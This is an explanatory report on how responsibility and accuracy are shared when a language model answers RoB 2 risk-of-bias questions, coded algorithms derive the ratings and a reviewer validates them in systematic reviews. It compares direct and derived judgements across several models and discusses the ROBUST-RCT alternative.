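# Who is responsible when a model proposes, a published procedure decides and a person validates: risk-of-bias assessment and similar decisions

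## What does it mean for a model to propose, a procedure to decide and a person to validate?

Risk-of-bias assessment is a step in a systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question using a method fixed in advance. In this step, reviewers judge the risk that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting have distorted its result. Some teams now divide the work. A language model proposes answers to set questions about the study, a published procedure decides the rating from those answers, and a person validates the outcome by checking it before anyone uses it. This division could save labour, but it makes it harder to say who is responsible when a rating is wrong.

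*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its web tool of the same name with a trial that compared a nasal spray of fluticasone furoate, a steroid, with a placebo in children with asthma. In one of the trial's results, the change in score on an asthma-control questionnaire did not differ between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.5). A reviewer uploads the trial report. The software splits it into paragraphs and works through the questions of RoB 2, the 2019 tool for judging risk of bias in one result of a randomised trial. RoB 2 comes from Cochrane, an international non-profit that produces systematic reviews on health. For each question, the software retrieves the three paragraphs most similar to it on a numerical measure, and a language model returns an answer with a short explanation.

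One question is whether the carers and the people delivering the treatment knew which spray each child was getting. The software retrieved three paragraphs, but two are about asthma scores. According to the third, an independent pharmacy kept the randomisation list, investigators and participants did not know the allocation, and the placebo looked the same as the drug. The natural answer is "no" or "probably no", and the reviewer can accept the model's proposed answer or change it.

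Code then applies the RoB 2 flowcharts. If the answers to this question and the matching one about the participants are both "no", the code skips the questions about departures from the planned treatment and moves to the question of whether the trial's analysis was appropriate. Suppose four of the five kinds of bias are rated "low" and the fifth is rated "some concerns" because no analysis plan is on record. The overall rating is then "some concerns", and it enters the review under the reviewers' names.

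### What the rating is for

Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without any flaws would show. They distinguish it from quality, a vaguer idea that can include features with no inherent connection to bias, such as a sample size calculation. The risk-of-bias rating applies to a single result, not the whole trial. Cochrane's *About Risk of Bias 2 (RoB 2)* gives the example of a trial whose figure for deaths may be at low risk of bias at the end of treatment but at high risk two years later, because the investigators have lost touch with many participants.

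The ratings affect which trials count towards the answer. Most reviews of treatments aim to produce a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from several trials. Reviewers may pool only the results at low risk, or pool everything and then repeat the calculation without the riskier results to see whether the answer changes. Sterne and colleagues recommend dividing the meta-analysis by overall rating as the default. The ratings also feed into GRADE, a scheme for grading how certain a body of evidence is, so many "high" ratings can weaken a review's conclusion even if the pooled figure stays the same. Guideline panels rely on such conclusions. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) note in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* that the same data may lead to different recommendations if two research groups rate the same trials differently.

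Reviewers want help mainly because the work is slow. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), experienced reviewers took an average of 31.5 minutes per trial and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9, not counting any time a person would spend checking its output. Chintalapati and colleagues drew their trials from a pool of 2,334 reports on child health, which would take one reviewer close to 1,170 hours at half an hour each. A trial that contributes several results to a review may also need several assessments. *RobotReviewer* (Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, 2015) cites the requirement to assess bias as an important reason why Cochrane reviews fall out of date. The work is also inconsistent even among experts, according to *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi,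 Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026).

### What each part receives and returns

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trial report or passages from it, one question, and guidance on how to answer it | One of five answers, usually with an explanation |
| Procedure | The answers, and nothing else | A rating for each of five kinds of bias, and one overall rating |
| Person | Whatever the software displays: answers, passages, explanations, ratings | Acceptance, a corrected answer, or a different rating with a reason |

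Signalling questions are narrow questions about the trial, answered with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. The version of RoB 2 that Chintalapati and colleagues used has 22 of them. Domain judgements are the ratings for the five kinds of bias. Each domain judgement is low, some concerns or high, as is the overall judgement. A derived judgement is a rating that the procedure computes from the answers. The same answers always produce the same derived judgement, whether a person or a model supplied them.

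The person who validates can correct an answer or override the rating. After a correction, the procedure runs again, so the new rating still follows from the recorded answers. An override replaces the rating but leaves the answers unchanged, so the recorded rating no longer follows from them. This is why Sterne and colleagues ask reviewers to justify any departure from the algorithm.

The procedure therefore "decides" only in the sense that its output stands unless a person changes it. According to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), the Cochrane handbook chapter on RoB 2, the algorithms propose judgements, which review authors should verify and change where they think it appropriate, so formally a person makes the final decision.

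A person can validate at different stages of the sequence, and the checks are very different. In ROBOTO2, the reviewer goes through the answers, with the retrieved passages alongside, before the overall rating appears. A team could instead let the model and the code run to the end and show the reviewer a finished rating. Cochrane also asks review teams to place their agreed answers to every signalling question in a public repository, so that editors, peer reviewers and readers can repeat the check later.

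### Other ways to divide the work

A model can rate a trial directly, without any procedure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, built such a system, TRoB-1, for RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. A clinician selects a passage from the trial report, and the model returns a rating for one kind of bias and a supporting quotation from the passage. The model then generates a brief explanation based on that rating.

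That order matters to anyone who later has to defend the rating. Under RoB 2, the answers come first and produce the rating, so a reader can find the answer that determined it. In TRoB-1, the explanation comes after the rating and plays no part in producing it. Li and colleagues concede that such explanations, which the software generates to support the model's own ratings, may have influenced the clinicians who checked them.

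Two people can also do the whole job by themselves. Marshall and colleagues describe this as current practice, with two reviewers assessing each trial independently and then reaching a consensus. Li and colleagues used the same method to get the human ratings they scored their model against. Their two reviewers, each with more than ten years' experience of teaching evidence-based medicine, took 39.5 and 45.3 minutes per trial. They agreed on 149 of 161 ratings, discussed the remaining 12, and took those they could not resolve to a senior expert.

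The 12 disagreements are useful because they mark the hard cases, and they could appear only because the reviewers worked independently. A validator who starts from the model's answer gives a weaker signal of which cases are hard, because that answer may have anchored their judgment, a risk that Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge for ROBOTO2. Marshall and colleagues suggested a compromise: using the machine in place of one of the two reviewers while the other still makes an independent assessment. This preserves the signal but saves much less work, because one person must still rate every trial from scratch.

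In some other fields, the model and the code only supply information for a person's decision. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes this principle for investment banks: "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human" (an LLM is a large language model). Code might calculate a revenue multiple, but no rule converts it into a decision, so a banker has to make one. By contrast, a reviewer who opens a completed RoB 2 assessment finds a rating already in place and can accept it by doing nothing.

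*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes the other extreme, a program that answers business questions from a company's database without anyone validating the individual answers. Lee's motto for the design is that the model proposes and rules dispose. The model works out which business measure a phrase refers to and writes the database query, and fixed rules determine whether the program answers, asks for clarification or declines.

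### How the arrangement came about

The scoping review *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* (2024) dates the first automated tool for assessing risk of bias to early 2016, when RobotReviewer appeared in print. Marshall and colleagues trained it on 12,808 trial reports, using the ratings Cochrane reviewers had given those trials. For each of six kinds of bias in RoB 1, it rated the risk as low or not low and picked out supporting sentences. Its ratings agreed with those in Cochrane reviews 71.0% of the time, while two Cochrane reviews that rated the same trial agreed 78.3% of the time. In a later user study, *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), the program proposed ratings and reviewers accepted or amended them, with no procedure in between to decide.

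RoB 2, which supplied the procedure, was designed for human reviewers. Studies of RoB 1 had found only moderate agreement between reviewers, and Sterne and colleagues added signalling questions and algorithms partly in the hope of improving it. They piloted drafts with experienced and novice reviewers. RoB 2 also happens to suit language models, because it consists of short questions with a fixed set of answers, and a programmer can turn its flowcharts into code.

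Researchers then tested language models on RoB 2. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) tested an early model on 100 trials. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answer the signalling questions and rate the risk of bias itself, so they could compare the ratings derived from its answers with those it gave directly. ROBOTO2 later combined a model, the flowcharts and a reviewer in one working tool. The field has not settled on this design, however. In November 2026, Li and colleagues chose RoB 1 for their system, noting that most reviews published outside Cochrane still use it.

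### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for a rating may mean any of four things, and the answers need not name the same party.

People who ask who is responsible for a wrong rating may be asking what caused it. Huang and colleagues found that their model sometimes misread how many participants had entered and completed a trial. It then gave a wrong answer about missing data, and the error carried over into later questions on the same subject. If this leads to a wrong rating, the misreading is the cause.

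They may be asking whose task it was. Suppose a review team assigns the nasal-spray trial to one of its members, who accepts the proposed rating without opening the report. That reviewer has neglected the task, even if the rating is correct.

Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a judgement. When an editor queries the "some concerns" judgement on the nasal-spray result, someone on the review team has to reply with reference to the trial. Ahuja sets a similar standard for banking, called "bankable", which requires that a banker or compliance reviewer be able to defend the output to a regulator with the underlying documents in hand.

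Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation. A company that sells rating software might owe a customer damages under their contract, even if nobody at the company has read the trial it rated.

A single instruction can conflate several of these. Li and colleagues told their clinicians to check each output against the source, revise it when necessary and "take responsibility for the final judgment". The instruction gives them a task and makes them answerable for the outcome. It cannot make them the cause of an error the model introduced, and it would not settle liability in court.

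In the three-part arrangement, the model is best placed to cause an error but cannot answer for it. It can generate reasons on request, but an editor cannot hold it to them or ask it to bear the consequences. The procedure receives answers but never the trial report, and it processes a wrong answer exactly as it would a right one. Even rules written to catch mistakes can let wrong answers through. During the development of Lee's program, 14 of the 86 answers that passed its automatic checks were wrong. The checks before and after each query also relied on the same definitions, so both could miss an error in a definition.

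How easily a person can validate an answer depends on what the screen shows. In one case that Huang and colleagues describe, the model quoted a statement that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Microsoft Excel's RAND function, but answered "no information" to the question whether the allocation sequence was random. A validator can notice this contradiction at once if the quotation appears next to the answer, but would have to go back to the trial report to find it if only the finished rating is shown.

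## How does the RoB 2 procedure turn answers into a judgement, and what does it leave open?

Before answering the first signalling question in an RoB 2 assessment, the review team makes choices that no algorithm makes for it. Under the full official guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the team specifies the two treatments it is comparing, the outcome, and the exact numerical result it will assess. It also lists its sources, such as the journal article, the trial protocol and the registry entry.

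The team must also choose between two effects of interest. The effect of assignment is what results from allocating people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. The effect of adherence is what results from following the treatment as the trial protocol specifies. A health service deciding whether to offer a screening programme would want to know the effect of assignment, while a person deciding whether to attend would care more about the effect of adherence.

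This choice can change the rating. Higgins and colleagues describe a trial of surgery for herniated discs in which, after two years, only 60% of the patients assigned to surgery had undergone it, as had 45% of those assigned to other care. One analysis compared the patients in their original groups. This analysis is appropriate for estimating the effect of assignment, so Domain 2, which covers deviations from the intended treatment, could be rated "low" if the patients switched for reasons that also arise in ordinary care. It counts as inappropriate for estimating the effect of adherence, so the proposed rating would be "high" if the team had decided to examine non-adherence.

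### Domain 1 in full

Domain 1 concerns the randomisation process. It has three questions, and all of them apply to every trial.

Question 1.1 is whether the allocation sequence, which determines who gets which treatment, was random. Computer-generated numbers or shuffled envelopes justify a "yes", but alternation or allocation by date of birth does not. Question 1.2 is whether the sequence was concealed until each participant had been enrolled and assigned. A recruiter who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can turn a very ill person away, or delay their entry until the next assignment is the active drug. Question 1.3 is whether differences between the groups at the start of the trial suggest a problem with the randomisation.

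"Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating, as do "no" and "probably no", so each question has three distinct answers. The table covers all 27 combinations, with "yes" and "no" including the "probably" versions.

| 1.2 Allocation concealed? | 1.1 Sequence random? | 1.3 Baseline differences suggest a problem? | Proposed judgement | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no information | No or no information | Low | 4 |
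| Yes | Yes or no information | Yes | Some concerns | 2 |
| Yes | No | Any answer | Some concerns | 3 |
| No information | Any answer | No or no information | Some concerns | 6 |
| No information | Any answer | Yes | High | 3 |
| No | Any answer | Any answer | High | 9 |

Higgins and colleagues set out these rules both as written criteria and as a table of answers, and the two do not quite match. The table has no row for a trial with a concealed but non-random sequence and no sign of a baseline problem. Under the written criteria, such a trial gets "some concerns". A programmer who worked from the table alone would leave two of the 27 combinations of answers without a rating.

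Question 1.2 has the most influence. For a trial with a random sequence and unremarkable baseline differences, the domain judgement is "low" if the answer to 1.2 is "probably yes", "some concerns" if it is "no information", and "high" if it is "no". A "no" to 1.2 leads to "high" whatever the other two answers are.

Question 1.1 matters much less, because "yes" and "no information" lead to the same rating in every row. The model that Huang and colleagues tested answered "no information" to this question even though it had quoted the sentence about Excel's RAND function. That mistake could not have changed the Domain 1 judgement, but the same mistake on question 1.2 could have.

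But trial reports often give little detail about concealment. Higgins and colleagues cite a review in which 45% of trials in journals that endorse CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials, described concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Reviewers therefore often have to infer the answer. In the nasal-spray trial, an independent pharmacy kept the randomisation list. Under the guidance, reviewers can answer "yes" where an independent pharmacy controls the allocation, but keeping the list is not quite the same as assigning each child. One reviewer might answer "probably yes" and a stricter one "no information", and this difference alone could change the judgement from "low" to "some concerns".

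A different problem arises with question 1.3, where the algorithm can conflict with the written guidance. Under the guidance, an imbalance in an important prognostic factor should put a trial at high risk if it is large enough to distort the result and very unlikely to be due to chance (for example, a p-value below 0.001). But if the answers to 1.1 and 1.2 are both "yes", the algorithm proposes only "some concerns", so a reviewer who follows the guidance has to override the algorithm. An accompanying remark calls for careful investigation and allows a final judgement of either "low" or "high".

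### The other four domains and the overall judgement

Many of the remaining questions apply only after certain earlier answers. For the effect of assignment, the next table lists the questions, when each applies and how the answers lead to a judgement. "No information" counts as neither "yes" nor "no", and any combination of answers that fits neither of the last two columns gives "some concerns".

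| Domain | Questions and routing | "Low" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Deviations from intended interventions | 2.1 Were participants aware of their treatment? 2.2 Were carers and people delivering it aware? 2.3 (unless both are "no") Did deviations arise because of the trial context? 2.4 (if 2.3 is "yes") Were they likely to affect the outcome? 2.5 (unless 2.4 is "no") Were they balanced between groups? 2.6 Was the analysis appropriate? 2.7 (unless 2.6 is "yes") Could the analysis have had a substantial impact on the result? | 2.6 is "yes", and either 2.1 and 2.2 are both "no" or 2.3 is "no" | 2.3 is "yes", 2.4 is not "no" and 2.5 is not "yes"; or 2.6 is not "yes" and 2.7 is not "no" |
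| 3. Missing outcome data | 3.1 Were data available for all or nearly all participants? 3.2 (unless 3.1 is "yes") Is there evidence that missing data did not bias the result? 3.3 (if 3.2 is "no") Could missingness depend on the true outcome? 3.4 (unless 3.3 is "no") Is it likely that it did? | 3.1 is "yes", 3.2 is "yes" or 3.3 is "no" | 3.4 applies and is not "no" |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | 4.1 Was the method inappropriate? 4.2 Could measurement have differed between groups? 4.3 (unless 4.1 or 4.2 is "yes") Were assessors aware of the treatment? 4.4 (unless 4.3 is "no") Could this have influenced them? 4.5 (unless 4.4 is "no") Is it likely that it did? | 4.1 is not "yes", 4.2 is "no", and 4.3 or 4.4 is "no" | 4.1 or 4.2 is "yes"; or 4.5 applies and is not "no" |
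| 5. Selection of the reported result | 5.1 Did the analysis follow a plan finalised before unblinded data were available? 5.2 Is the result likely to be a selection from several measurements? 5.3 Or from several analyses? | 5.1 is "yes", and 5.2 and 5.3 are "no" | 5.2 or 5.3 is "yes" |

Domain 3 shows how the routing works. A trial with outcome data for nearly everyone is rated "low" after one question. If too many data are missing, the reviewer looks for evidence that this did not bias the result, such as an analysis using different plausible values for the missing outcomes. Without such evidence, the reviewer considers why people left. In a trial of a treatment for depression, participants who still feel depressed may be less likely to return for their final assessment. The reviewer judges whether something like this could have happened (question 3.3) and, if so, whether it probably did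 (question 3.4). The answer to 3.4 determines whether the rating is "some concerns" or "high".

The overall judgement is "low" if all five domains are low, and "high" if any domain is high. Otherwise it is normally "some concerns", but Higgins and colleagues also allow "high" when concerns in several domains together substantially lower confidence in the result. They do not specify how many domains this takes, and 26 of the 32 possible patterns with no "high" domain contain at least two ratings of "some concerns". Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023), in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, list raising the judgement to "high" in this way as an optional override. Two teams can therefore follow the rules, give identical answers to every question and publish different overall judgements.

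### What the procedure leaves to the reviewer

The official wording of RoB 2 leaves room for subjective judgement. Higgins and colleagues stress that the word "judgement" is important and call their mapping from answers to judgements "only a suggested decision tree". Sterne and colleagues say only that the signalling questions "seek to be reasonably factual". The tool divides one large judgement into smaller ones and records each, but several of these still require a good deal of interpretation.

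The 2019 guidance does not recommend which results a team should assess, or how many. In *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026) had to work out their own method for a review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. They chose the two outcomes that the trials measured most often, preferred urine or breath tests to participants' own reports, and took the measurement closest to the end of treatment. This gave them 49 results to assess from 34 trials.

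The review team's plans also affect the answers in Domain 5, because the questions about selective reporting cover only results that the review could have used. Suppose a trial measured depression on two scales and published only the more favourable result. Under the guidance, this is not a selection problem if the review accepts only the scale used for that result, but a team that accepts both scales could rate the same result "high".

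The "probably" answers leave even more room for judgement. Sterne and colleagues explain that "yes" typically implies firm evidence and "probably yes" a judgement. In their example, an experienced trials unit runs a large trial and publishes it in a journal with strict word limits, and the article does not describe how the investigators generated the random sequence. A reviewer would still be likely to answer "probably yes". The mapping then treats this inference the same as a documented fact, so a reader can tell which it was only from the recorded answer and the reason beside it.

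Reviewers can also differ on how to interpret a trial report's silence. Question 2.3 is whether deviations arose because of the trial context, for example because people in the control group felt unlucky and sought treatment elsewhere. Trial reports seldom settle this. Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, answered "no information" for most of their trials of services that help older people stay independent. D'Souza and colleagues answered "no" or "probably no" unless they found a specific concern. For an unblinded trial with an appropriate analysis, Crocker's convention leads to "some concerns" and D'Souza's to "low". The guidance supports both conventions, because "yes" requires evidence or strong reason to believe that such deviations occurred, but "no information" may also be appropriate.

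Missing data pose a similar problem. Higgins and colleagues reject any general threshold for how much missing data is acceptable. In their example, a treatment group has 1,000 people, and outcomes are known for 900. If 18 of those 900 died, the observed death rate is 2%. If 20 of the 100 people with unknown outcomes also died, the true rate is 3.8%, nearly double, although only 10% of the data were missing.

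This is sound statistics but hard to apply consistently across hundreds of results. When Crocker and colleagues first followed the guidance, they rated almost every result with missing data "high", even where losses were small and similar in both groups. They then set their own cut-offs, treating results with up to 5% missing as nearly complete and rating those with more than 45% missing "high". For results in between, they considered how well the amount of missing data and the reasons for it were balanced between the groups. A team that assesses 860 results, as Crocker's did, needs some rule to keep its answers consistent, although Moore and colleagues advise against arbitrary thresholds.

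Finally, Higgins and colleagues give some idea of when an override might be reasonable. For instance, concealment may matter less if the participants all have a similar prognosis or if nobody involved holds strong beliefs about the treatments.

In the nasal-spray example, only Domain 5 was rated "some concerns", because no analysis plan was on record. Moore and colleagues write that reviewers who lack such documents may still judge the domain "low" if the outcome, scale, time point and analysis are what one would expect in that field. To do so here, a reviewer would have to answer "probably yes" to question 5.1 or override the algorithm. Either step would change the overall judgement to "low", since the other four domains are already low.

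Crocker and colleagues went further and adopted a standing rule of this kind. For outcomes such as death, which investigators can measure in only one way, they rated Domain 5 "low" with or without an analysis plan, as long as the report gave the number of participants affected. They published the rule and their reasons, so a reader who disagrees can see where they departed from the default.

### How reviewers use the tool in practice

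Many review teams do not apply the procedure as its developers intended. *Ten tips* draws on 144 reviews and protocols using RoB 2 that two of its authors peer reviewed as Cochrane editors. These editors often found that teams had skipped signalling questions, given no support for their answers, or not used the algorithm at all. In Domain 2, teams often left out the questions about the analysis. Others went straight to "high" because participants knew which treatment they were getting, without asking whether this had led to any deviations.

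One team rated Domain 1 "high" because age and two other characteristics differed between the groups, quoting "p < 0.1". Differences of that size are common in properly randomised trials. Higgins and colleagues calculate that with 250 people per group and five prognostic factors, each affecting 20% of participants, at least one factor has a 23% chance of differing by more than seven percentage points. Under the Domain 1 algorithm, even a correct "yes" to question 1.3 gives "high" only when the answer to 1.2 is "no" or "no information", so the team also bypassed the algorithm if the trial had concealed its allocation properly.

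In a survey of published reviews, Minozzi and colleagues (2022) also found that many applied RoB 2 to whole trials instead of individual results, and that low-quality reviews departed from the guidance more often. According to D'Souza and colleagues' summary of that study, 69% of the reviews it could assess had followed the guidance, but only 29% of those with more than one main outcome had. A later study of non-Cochrane reviews found that about four in five rated whole trials, and fewer than one in ten presented a complete assessment.

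Giving a whole trial one rating can distort the results. Moore and colleagues describe a team that made a single judgement for atrial fibrillation, heart rate and adverse effects. Much of the data on adverse effects was missing, so the team rated the risk of bias "high", which was too harsh for the other two outcomes.

Even careful users can misstate the rules. In their examples of how they applied the tool, D'Souza and colleagues write that Domain 2 could only be "some concerns" or "high" if the people delivering a treatment probably knew who was receiving it. The official mapping still allows "low" if no deviations arose because of the trial context, as they say in their note on the next question. Software with the mapping built in would not make this mistake.

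Much less is known about how often reviewers deliberately override the algorithm. Crocker and colleagues considered an override for each domain and recorded their reasons, but the surveys of published reviews focus on whether reviewers followed the guidance and how completely they reported their assessments. When a review publishes only its ratings, a reader cannot tell a deliberate override from a mistake.

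The problem also appears with ROBINS-I, a related tool for studies without randomisation. In *Cochrane's risk of bias tool for non-randomized studies (ROBINS-I) is frequently misapplied*, Igelström, Campbell and colleagues (2021) found that unexplained departures from the guidance were common and that it was mostly unclear whether they were deliberate. Most of the studies that reviewers had rated "low" would have received a stricter rating under the recommended process. The ratings in Moore and colleagues' examples are mostly too harsh, so misuse does not consistently push ratings in one direction.

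### ROBUST-RCT and the case for a simpler tool

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Development of ROBUST-RCT* that RoB 2 sacrifices practicality for rigour. They object to its unintuitive domain names, to algorithms with up to seven questions, and to phrases such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". They suggest that this complexity may explain why relatively few non-Cochrane reviews use RoB 2 and why reviewers often misapply it. They consider it a particular problem because less experienced team members often do the assessments. They also cite studies in which independent raters agreed poorly.

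Their alternative, ROBUST-RCT, has six core items and eight optional ones. Each core item has two steps. For the item on blinding participants, a reviewer first records whether the trial blinded them, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The review team then judges how much risk of bias follows, from "definitely low" to "definitely high". The first five items have no "no information" option, so reviewers must infer a reasonable answer when a report is unclear.

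For the item on missing data, by contrast, the team either sets its own percentage thresholds, which RoB 2's developers discourage, or tests the effect of missing data across the whole meta-analysis.

ROBUST-RCT thus relies on a person's judgement where RoB 2 uses an algorithm. Wang and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could complete only the first step for the first five items and leave the second step to experienced reviewers. A team using a language model could divide the work in the same way, with the model reporting what happened in the trial and a person judging what it means. The person would then make the judgement directly instead of checking one that the procedure had derived. However, no fixed rule would connect the recorded facts to the rating, so a reader could not recompute the rating.

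The evidence that ROBUST-RCT is easier to use is still limited. Wang and colleagues asked 15 junior reviewers to think aloud while each applied the tool to one difficult trial. Four of the first five made mistakes on an item about whether the analysis kept participants in their original groups, so the panel removed it from the core list. Later participants assessed the core items correctly, as judged by agreement with two of the tool's developers. Wang and colleagues did not compare ROBUST-RCT with RoB 2 on the same trials.

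Julian Higgins, one of RoB 2's lead developers, had already responded to complaints about its complexity before ROBUST-RCT appeared, in a 2023 paper with Moore and colleagues. They accept that users find RoB 2 difficult and slow, but attribute this partly to the subject, since assessing bias requires knowledge of how trials work and how investigators analyse them. They also cite an evaluation in which RoB 2 took about as long as other tools and gave more accurate assessments. They recommend that review teams keep the tool and prepare better by including at least one member who knows the guidance well, piloting the tool on a few trials, and writing down how to answer the questions for that particular review.

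D'Souza and colleagues, who knew of ROBUST-RCT, followed this advice and found their own guidance document critically important for consistency. Both preparation and assessment take time, however. Crocker and colleagues spent an average of almost six hours of staff time on each trial, including consensus meetings. None of the 860 results they assessed received an overall rating of "low".

Software that handles the routing and the mapping removes only part of the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe. A reviewer or a model still has to determine whether a control group sought extra treatment because of the trial, or whether people dropped out because they were getting worse, often from a report that does not mention the subject.

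## Is a judgement more accurate when the procedure derives it than when the model gives it directly?

The RoB 2 algorithms are public and fit in a model's prompt, so a review team does not strictly need code to apply them. Where researchers have compared them, judgements derived by the procedure have usually been at least as accurate as those the model gives directly, but the advantage ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

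### What separating the steps can change

Code gives the same rating for the same answers, and anyone can check it line by line against the official guidance. A language model doesn't allow this kind of check, and its ratings can change between runs. When Huang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice on the same trials, the overall judgements from the two runs agreed less than 70% of the time for one group of trials.

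A derived judgement and a direct one can differ only when the model departs from the algorithm. Suppose a model answers that a trial's allocation sequence was random and concealed and that baseline differences suggest no problem, but then rates Domain 1 "some concerns". Code would derive "low" from the same answers. If those answers are correct, the code corrects the model's rating. But suppose the trial report says nothing useful about concealment, so the correct answer to question 1.2 is "no information" and the correct rating is "some concerns". The model's direct rating is then correct despite its wrong answer to 1.2, and the code would replace it with an incorrect "low".

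The net gain in accuracy from deriving judgements is the share of cases in which only the derived judgement is right, minus the share in which only the direct one is right. It cannot be larger than the share in which the two differ. If a model's direct judgements always followed the algorithm, deriving them would gain nothing, however many of the model's answers were wrong, because the code does not correct those answers.

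### Forty trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Huang and colleagues drew 46 trials at random from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 2, half from reviews of the effect of assignment and half from reviews of the effect of adherence. They used six to develop the prompt, which left 20 of each kind for testing. Three reviewers assessed every trial independently and then agreed on the reference judgements used to score the model.

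The model assessed each trial twice. Its prompt asked for the relevant information, an answer to each signalling question and a rating for each domain. The team then used Excel to apply the RoB 2 algorithm to the answers. The model's rating and the algorithm's judgement came from the same output, so comparing them tests only the final step, from answers to judgement. The comparison does not show how well a model would rate trials without answering the questions first.

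The model matched the reviewers' answers to the signalling questions 83.2% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 77.5% to 88.9%). If errors were independent, a model with this accuracy would get all three Domain 1 questions right 58% of the time, but its Domain 1 judgements were right 85% of the time. One reason is that the algorithm often gives the same rating for different answers, such as "yes" and "no information" on question 1.1.

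The table shows how many assessments matched the reference judgement. Each trial counts twice because the model assessed it twice. The last column gives the score a rater would get by always choosing the most common reference rating, without reading the trials.

| Judgement | Assessments | Direct | Derived | Commonest rating every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 80 | 68 | 68 | 44 |
| Domain 2, assignment | 40 | 26 | 27 | 22 |
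| Domain 2, adherence | 40 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Domain 3 | 80 | 67 | 67 | 56 |
| Domain 4 | 80 | 61 | 68 | 40 |
| Domain 5 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 44 |
| Overall, assignment | 40 | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| Overall, adherence | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |

The largest gain was in Domain 2 for adherence, where accuracy rose from 55% to 95%, or 16 more correct assessments out of 40, equivalent to eight of the 20 trials. Overall accuracy for the same trials rose from 70% to 90%, equivalent to four trials. When the model gave ratings directly, it sometimes did not follow the algorithm and tended to choose "some concerns", and using code to derive the ratings removed that tendency.

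However, these 20 trials are a weak test. The reviewers rated 19 of them "high" in Domain 2 and all 20 "high" overall, mainly because the trial reports contained little information about adherence. Rating every trial "high" would have done as well as the derived judgements in Domain 2 and better overall, so the result cannot show whether the pipeline distinguishes high-risk from low-risk trials. The trials also came from only four Cochrane reviews and mostly concerned lung disease.

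Domain 4 provides better evidence, because the reviewers' ratings were mixed and the number of correct assessments still rose from 61 to 68. But the gain disappears when the ratings in the original Cochrane reviews are the reference, since direct and derived judgements each matched those in 54 of 80 assessments.

For the effect of assignment, deriving the judgement made almost no difference. The overall judgement was right in 26 of 40 assessments whether the procedure derived it or the model gave it directly. Always choosing "some concerns" would have been right in 30. Assignment is the more common case in practice, as it was the effect of interest in 83 of the 86 Cochrane reviews that the team found eligible.

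Separation also saved little time. The average saving of 29.6 minutes per trial (95% confidence interval 25.6 to 33.6) came almost entirely from having the model read the trial, which it does under either design. The team found that accuracy improved when the model answered one signalling question at a time, but abandoned this approach because it was tedious and ran into limits on access to Claude.

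### Eight models on 626 trial results

A different team, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), built a larger test, LogiMed-RoB, in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*. It covers ten models and 860 trials, but only 201 of the trials (626 results) test RoB 2. The other 659 use the older RoB 1 and test whether a model finds the sentences that human assessors relied on.

For eight of the models, the team compared direct and derived domain judgements with published expert ratings. The table lists the models in order of how often their direct and derived judgements differed.

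| Model | Direct and derived differ | Direct correct | Derived correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.4% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.1% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 51.1% | 51.5% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 5.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 21.3% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5% | 46.4% | 66.6% | 20.1 |
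| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9% | 36.8% | 57.7% | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.6% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 23.5 |

The direct judgements of the three models at the bottom often contradicted the models' own answers, and these models' accuracy improved most when code applied the rules. Llama 4 Maverick's direct judgements were much less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its derived judgements were about as accurate, so it answered the questions reasonably well but failed to apply the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct judgements mostly followed the rules already, so using code could make little difference.

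The benefit also depends on the domain. In Domain 1, which has no routing, the direct judgement was 0.8 to 3.9 points more accurate for seven of the eight models. The largest gains from the procedure came in domains with routing. In Domain 3, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 62.3%.

GPT 5.1's results are harder to interpret. Its overall accuracy figures are equal for derived and direct judgements. In Domain 1, the reported figures favour the derived judgements by 11 points, but the paper's text describes the opposite result. In Domain 2, the reported accuracy is 45.7% for the derived judgements and 65.0% for the direct ones, but a separate count in the same paper favours the derived judgements. Some of the figures may be in the wrong column, so the overall tie is not good evidence for either design.

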